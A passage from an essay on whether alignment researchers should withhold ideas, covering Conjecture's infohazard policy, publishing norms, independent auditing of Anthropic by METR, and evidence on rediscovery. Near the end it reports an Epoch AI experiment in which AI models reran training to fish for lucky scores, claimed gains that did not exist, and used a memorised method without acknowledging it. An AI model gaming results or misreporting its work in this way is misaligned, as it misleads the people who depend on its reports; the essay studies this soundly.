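Each secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document, which lists who knows about the project and which facts they may share more widely. Everything else about a secret project is secret. Conjecture chose to restrict access to whole projects because a few large secrets are easier to keep track of than a hundred small ones, and it accepted that this would hide more than necessary. The infohazard coordinator, Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, knows every secret, settles disputes and can veto adding people to a project's list. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job.

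Conjecture used a short calculation to explain why it wouldn't trust its whole staff with everything. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, and their lapses are independent, the probability that nobody leaks is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, that is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95%, and 4% when it is 90%. For five people at 95%, it is 77%. If 30 people are each 95% reliable, cutting the list to five therefore protects secrets slightly better than reducing each person's chance of leaking from 5% to 1%.

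These probabilities are illustrative, because Conjecture hadn't measured how often people leak. Lapses may also not be independent. If the same office culture makes everyone careful or everyone careless, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than the formula suggests. The argument for short lists still holds, because adding a person never makes a leak less likely.

Conjecture listed five examples of infohazards. Three are obvious, namely code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific new theory that leads to such techniques. The other two are what Bostrom calls attention hazards, and involve techniques that other people have already published. Staff shouldn't let outsiders know that Conjecture has used one of these to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so.

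Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret is much easier than releasing one. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress should start that way. Releasing it requires two rounds of unanimous agreement among its members, as well as approval from outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, as the outside approvers. The imbalance makes sense because a company can reverse secrecy but not publication. However, it also lets one cautious member keep a harmless result private indefinitely.

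Conjecture asked its staff to practice what it called "meta-honesty". They shouldn't volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should admit that they were following an infohazard policy and explain why. Byrnes did much the same when he told Cannell that he had infohazard reasons for not explaining their disagreement. This approach conflicts somewhat with the rule about published techniques, because someone who talks freely about nine techniques but cites the policy when asked about a tenth reveals that the tenth is sensitive. One reader suggested preparing approved statements so that staff wouldn't have to work out on the spot what an answer might reveal.

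Conjecture's policy on secrecy between colleagues is close to the alternative that Taylor had proposed nine months earlier. Staff may tell each other that they are working on something secret, but nothing more. Conjecture would still have preferred that only people who needed to know were aware of how many secret projects there were. It also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on employees, especially young ones who socialized mostly with co-workers. It treated this partly as a security problem, since lonely or stressed people are more likely to reveal secrets. Two colleagues volunteered as confidants, and Conjecture considered other measures, such as not assigning anyone solely to closed projects, but didn't guarantee them.

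### Objections to Conjecture's policy

One reader worried first about the coordinator, who has power over many projects but may not be working on any of them. A team that has to wait for a busy person every time it wants to consult a colleague may finish months late. The reader wanted the coordinator to be obliged to answer very quickly whenever a team was stuck. Conjecture had given the coordinator a say in these decisions, but the published rules set no deadline for them.

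Another reader noticed that a secret gets harder to release as more people know it, because all of them have to agree. If each person independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to release a given result, a group of five would agree unanimously 59% of the time, and a group of twenty only 12% of the time. Secrets known to more people are also more likely to leak, so Conjecture's rules make the secrets most likely to leak the hardest to release. The reader called this a minor bug and suggested that the number of required approvals grow more slowly with the size of the group.

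More seriously, the policy sets out a process but hardly says what counts as hazardous. Its five examples are all about training networks faster. They don't help an alignment theorist in the usual position of having a new theory, such as one about how networks form goals, that might or might not suggest a better way to train them. Conjecture advised staff who were unsure to ask the project leader or the coordinator, and to assume risk when in doubt. It promised to write better guidelines for choosing a level after trying the policy for some months, and to discuss the rules with all its staff every quarter. One reader asked for a public follow-up after about six months, but noted that Conjecture might have trouble providing one without leaking something.

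## Does withholding work, and what does it cost?

Withholding an idea helps only if it slows capabilities research more than it slows safety research. Most critics focus on the harm to safety research, saying that secrecy keeps people from building on each other's work and lets mistakes go unnoticed. There is less evidence on whether secrecy slows capabilities research, and it comes mostly from published ideas.

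### Shutting out collaborators

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out the usual case for openness in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its answers. They think alignment is probably hard enough to need many people combining different approaches, which is much harder if the work isn't public. People with few connections lose the most from secrecy, because they don't see privately circulated documents and can't use secret work of their own to impress an employer or a funder.

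Hobbhahn and Chan propose what they call differential publishing. An author can send a private document to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper on a preprint server, or submit it to a conference. Each step reaches more people, but a smaller share of them care about alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend starting with the private document when the work could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing other work widely. They argue that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small number of researchers working on similar topics, so an author can get much of that benefit by sending the work to a short mailing list.

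Sharing work with an inner circle deals with duplicated effort better than with exclusion. Hobbhahn and Chan admit that the circle usually leaves out people who are new to the field. In the comments on their post, someone asked a supporter of closed research how it would work across organisations. The supporter had mostly meant keeping results inside a single research group, and had no better answer, "especially not for independent folk or small orgs". One idea was a website where authors choose who may read their work and readers sign an agreement not to use it for capabilities, but the supporter couldn't picture it working.

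Soares, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with outsiders. Another researcher they consulted thought the field should start on confidentiality agreements and habits of trust early, because building them later would take up time when it was most precious.

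Newcomers may have less reason to worry about publishing their own work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks an unmentored first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. That is a good reason for beginners to publish freely, but it doesn't give them access to the ideas shared only in private, which may be the best ones.

Nanda and Stephen Casper, another researcher who gave an opinion, also suggest that researchers should probably avoid projects that would be too dangerous to publish. Byrnes partly does this by studying the brain's reward function rather than its learning algorithm. The advice is less useful to someone who discovers the danger only after finishing the project.

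### Whose judgement of danger should bind?

A private circle works only if its members keep quiet even about ideas they consider harmless. Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, notes that alignment researchers disagree strongly about where the danger lies. If a colleague confides an idea that might speed up AGI, and the listener thinks it is trivial or plainly wrong, the listener may feel free to repeat it, perhaps in a post explaining why it doesn't matter.

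If everyone shares the ideas they personally consider safe, some dangerous ones will leak, since whoever is right about the danger will look wrong to most colleagues. Or people will stop confiding in anyone who sees the risk differently, and each group will talk only to itself. But if everyone defers to everyone else's fears, nobody can say anything. Ruthenis imagines a stranger in the street who insists that birds are an exfohazard, and thinks this gives nobody a reason to stop mentioning birds.

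Under Ruthenis's solution, the person who shares an idea decides whether the listener may pass it on, unless the listener already knew it or later discovers it through independent research. One reader thought the rule meant that nobody could discuss research Alice had described if Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous, and called that "a terrible policy". Ruthenis confirmed that only Alice's judgement counts in that case. In the clearest version of the rule, which came out of this exchange, anyone who would not otherwise have learned the idea before a certain date must keep quiet about it until then.

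This makes it safer to confide in people, but the date is a guess. Ruthenis points out that hearing an idea can steer a listener's research towards it, so that the listener later believes they discovered it independently and feels free to publish it. The rule also makes criticism harder. A listener who thinks the idea is wrong can tell the author but can't publish a refutation, even though other people may be making the same mistake.

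### Can an outsider check a secret?

When an author withholds an argument, readers can't correct it, as with Byrnes's unexplained factor of 100. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study showed that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. Nobody could have worked that out if the two teams had published only their conclusions.

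People who withhold research can answer that a trusted outsider could check it in private. The best recent test involves a laboratory's data rather than alignment theory. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

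The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

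Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Conjecture keeps secrets for the same reason. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers have some idea of where the gaps are.

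METR's access did lead to disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have set out to find one.

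But nobody else can repeat METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. More readers would help most with such ambiguous evidence. Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration can continue.

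A committee of the British parliament has since asked for the full version. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and that Anthropic accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing information did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

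Byrne also thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't tell whether this is true, because a company would redact much the same pages whether it was trying to protect the world or its lead. MIRI's silence was ambiguous in a similar way, though MIRI had no product to protect.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that private review is enough for now. Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop such standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

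This difficulty is worse for alignment theory, which has even fewer agreed tests than AI evaluation. A theory may be easier to share with reviewers, since it might fit in one document. But few people could judge, say, a new account of how networks form goals, and some of them will be working on rival accounts. Each reviewer is also one more person who must keep the secret. Conjecture planned to consult trusted outsiders about whether to release a result, but not about whether it was correct.

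### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano thinks secrecy about AI can itself be dangerous. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he wanted ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, to publish more of its tests of language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. This included results, descriptions of what the agents did well or badly, and small design improvements that would be hard to separate from the results.

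Christiano argues that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions. For example, they may assume a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also respond to what AI can visibly do. The people pushing hardest for progress already have a good sense of what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it caused.

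Part of that guess depends on an argument about timing. If people underinvest in language model agents now, easy improvements will accumulate and investors will rush to fund them later. Making the improvements earlier leaves fewer for that rush. Christiano estimated that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and that a later day was worth about twice as much because researchers would have more capable systems to study. On those estimates, the gain and loss cancel. He found a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, so the net effect ranges from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 days.

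The comparison of *p* × *d* with *s* in the first section assumes that a month lost now is equal to a month gained later. If Christiano is right, that overstates the harm of publishing some kinds of information, and the true value of *d* could be close to zero. But his argument depends on progress slowing down later. Byrnes expects his brain-like algorithm to lead to superintelligence within two years of its first impressive results, so he would have little reason to expect a later slowdown to make up for the lost time.

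Christiano also argued from the premise that language model agents might become as useful as humans before anyone saw serious "reward hacking", meaning AI that games its score instead of doing the task. Agents have since done this in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, described below. This casts doubt on the premise and weakens his claim that progress in agents is unusually safe. If anything, it strengthens his case for publishing tests of them.

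Christiano's case doesn't extend easily to alignment theory. Someone who already works with language models learns little from a published test result, but could learn a lot from an original idea about how to train them. Christiano also said he would strongly discourage anyone from deliberately improving agents as a way of making AI safer.

### Has safety research sped up AI?

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human judgements of which answers are better. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Casper wrote that it was "currently changing the world" and had prompted hasty retrospectives on whether that was good or bad.

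Christiano, who had helped develop the method, defended the work in one of these retrospectives in January 2023. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers did nearly as well, and that companies would have turned to human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that withholding the method would have left people underestimating their models for longer, followed by a more abrupt correction. Christiano was judging his own research, and his claims about what would have happened without it can't be tested. But his defence only requires that someone else would soon have found the method, even if it did advance capabilities.

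The route from safety research to capabilities is easier to trace in interpretability. Anthropic researchers had studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that notice when a sequence is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. Hobbhahn and Chan found two capabilities papers that cited this work as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed that it was. Their post was partly motivated by concern about H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a network design meant to process long texts with less computation than the transformer. The commenter who supported closed research named Hyena, a similar design, as a harm of publishing good interpretability work.

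Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few other cases. They wrote that most advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, not from a detailed understanding of networks. In a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, Chan said he knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He expected most attempts to build extra structure into networks to stop mattering once researchers scaled the networks up, although the same discussion lists a few exceptions, such as attention and residual connections.

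Chan's view of H3 looks less secure now that H3's descendant Mamba is used in large language models, including Nvidia's Nemotron series. But the research on induction heads may not have been decisive. H3's designers used the idea to work out what their network was missing, and they might have noticed the gap some other way.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford University, argues that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which earlier words matter, has led to many fundamental improvements. But the essay counts informal analysis by anyone trying to improve a model, not just safety researchers' publications. It is therefore good evidence that understanding networks helps people build better ones, but weaker evidence that safety researchers have supplied that understanding.

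The small number of known cases is also limited evidence that publishing is safe. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that a few findings have most of the impact, so an author who has published five harmless papers can infer little from them about a sixth that contains a major insight. They suspect that interpretability has done little for capabilities because it hasn't yet been good enough to help much with anything, including alignment. If authors hold back their most dangerous ideas, the published record contains mostly the safer ones.

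### How long does a withheld idea stay hidden?

In his retrospective, Christiano assumed that others would have found the same method, and in a later post he gave an example of independent discovery. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, people had independently discovered "chain of thought", which means having a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers, several times. OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. The idea didn't spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well. If one of the discoverers had kept quiet, it would have made almost no difference.

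Chain of thought was easy to discover independently, though. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tried it in an afternoon, and many people were looking for ways to get better answers out of the same model. An idea that takes years of reading neuroscience to arrive at might stay hidden for much longer. But people who withhold ideas rarely say so when somebody else publishes them, so alignment theory has no comparable record.

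AI systems may soon do much of the work of rediscovering withheld details. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure how well they do this. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It gave two AI models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each. Without internet access, each had to invent a training technique, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their improvement with that of the human invention.

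On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Sol had apparently copied parts of it from older methods. After correcting for this, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up.

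Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the human method without acknowledging it. It had evidently learned the method in training, since it searched the provided code for the abbreviation "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several bad results. No model matched the original score, including Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

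The experiment suggests that withholding an idea could still delay these AI models, at least when they work alone on a modest budget. It also suggests that a leaked idea may be less useful than its author fears, because the models had trouble making the method work even when they had the idea. However, publication has a new drawback. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that future AI systems might read safety research, and Astra shows how a published method can end up in a model that anyone may then use for research.

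But the experiment covered only one invention and a handful of models, and a different technique might have been easier to find. Large laboratories can run many more agents for much longer and have people choose the promising results. Epoch also measured whether the models could match an improvement in performance, which they could do with a different idea, and a theoretical insight might not improve a score at all. The experiment didn't test how quickly human researchers would have found the method, and they are still the most likely to rediscover an alignment theorist's idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) adds two case studies with similarly poor results, which makes it less likely that Epoch picked an unrepresentative example.

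Epoch's finding is compatible with METR's estimate, though the two seem to point in opposite directions. METR measured how fast a company full of expert researchers improves its models with AI's help, and only on well-specified tasks. Epoch asked AI to do the whole job, including coming up with the idea. AI can greatly speed up researchers who already know what to try, even if it is bad at deciding that itself.

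That kind of help would still shorten the time a withheld idea stays secret. Suppose researchers at their old pace would have needed 12 months to find the idea. If that time falls in proportion to METR's estimate, they would now need 6 months, or from 4 to about 9 over the range Mowshowitz gives. The real effect could be smaller, because METR didn't measure how often researchers have new ideas, and Anthropic may be moving faster than everyone else.

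Researchers who withhold ideas could collect better evidence. They could give a dated, sealed description of each idea to someone they trust, and open it when someone else publishes the same idea. After a few years they would know how long their secrets had lasted, though only for the ideas that others had published.
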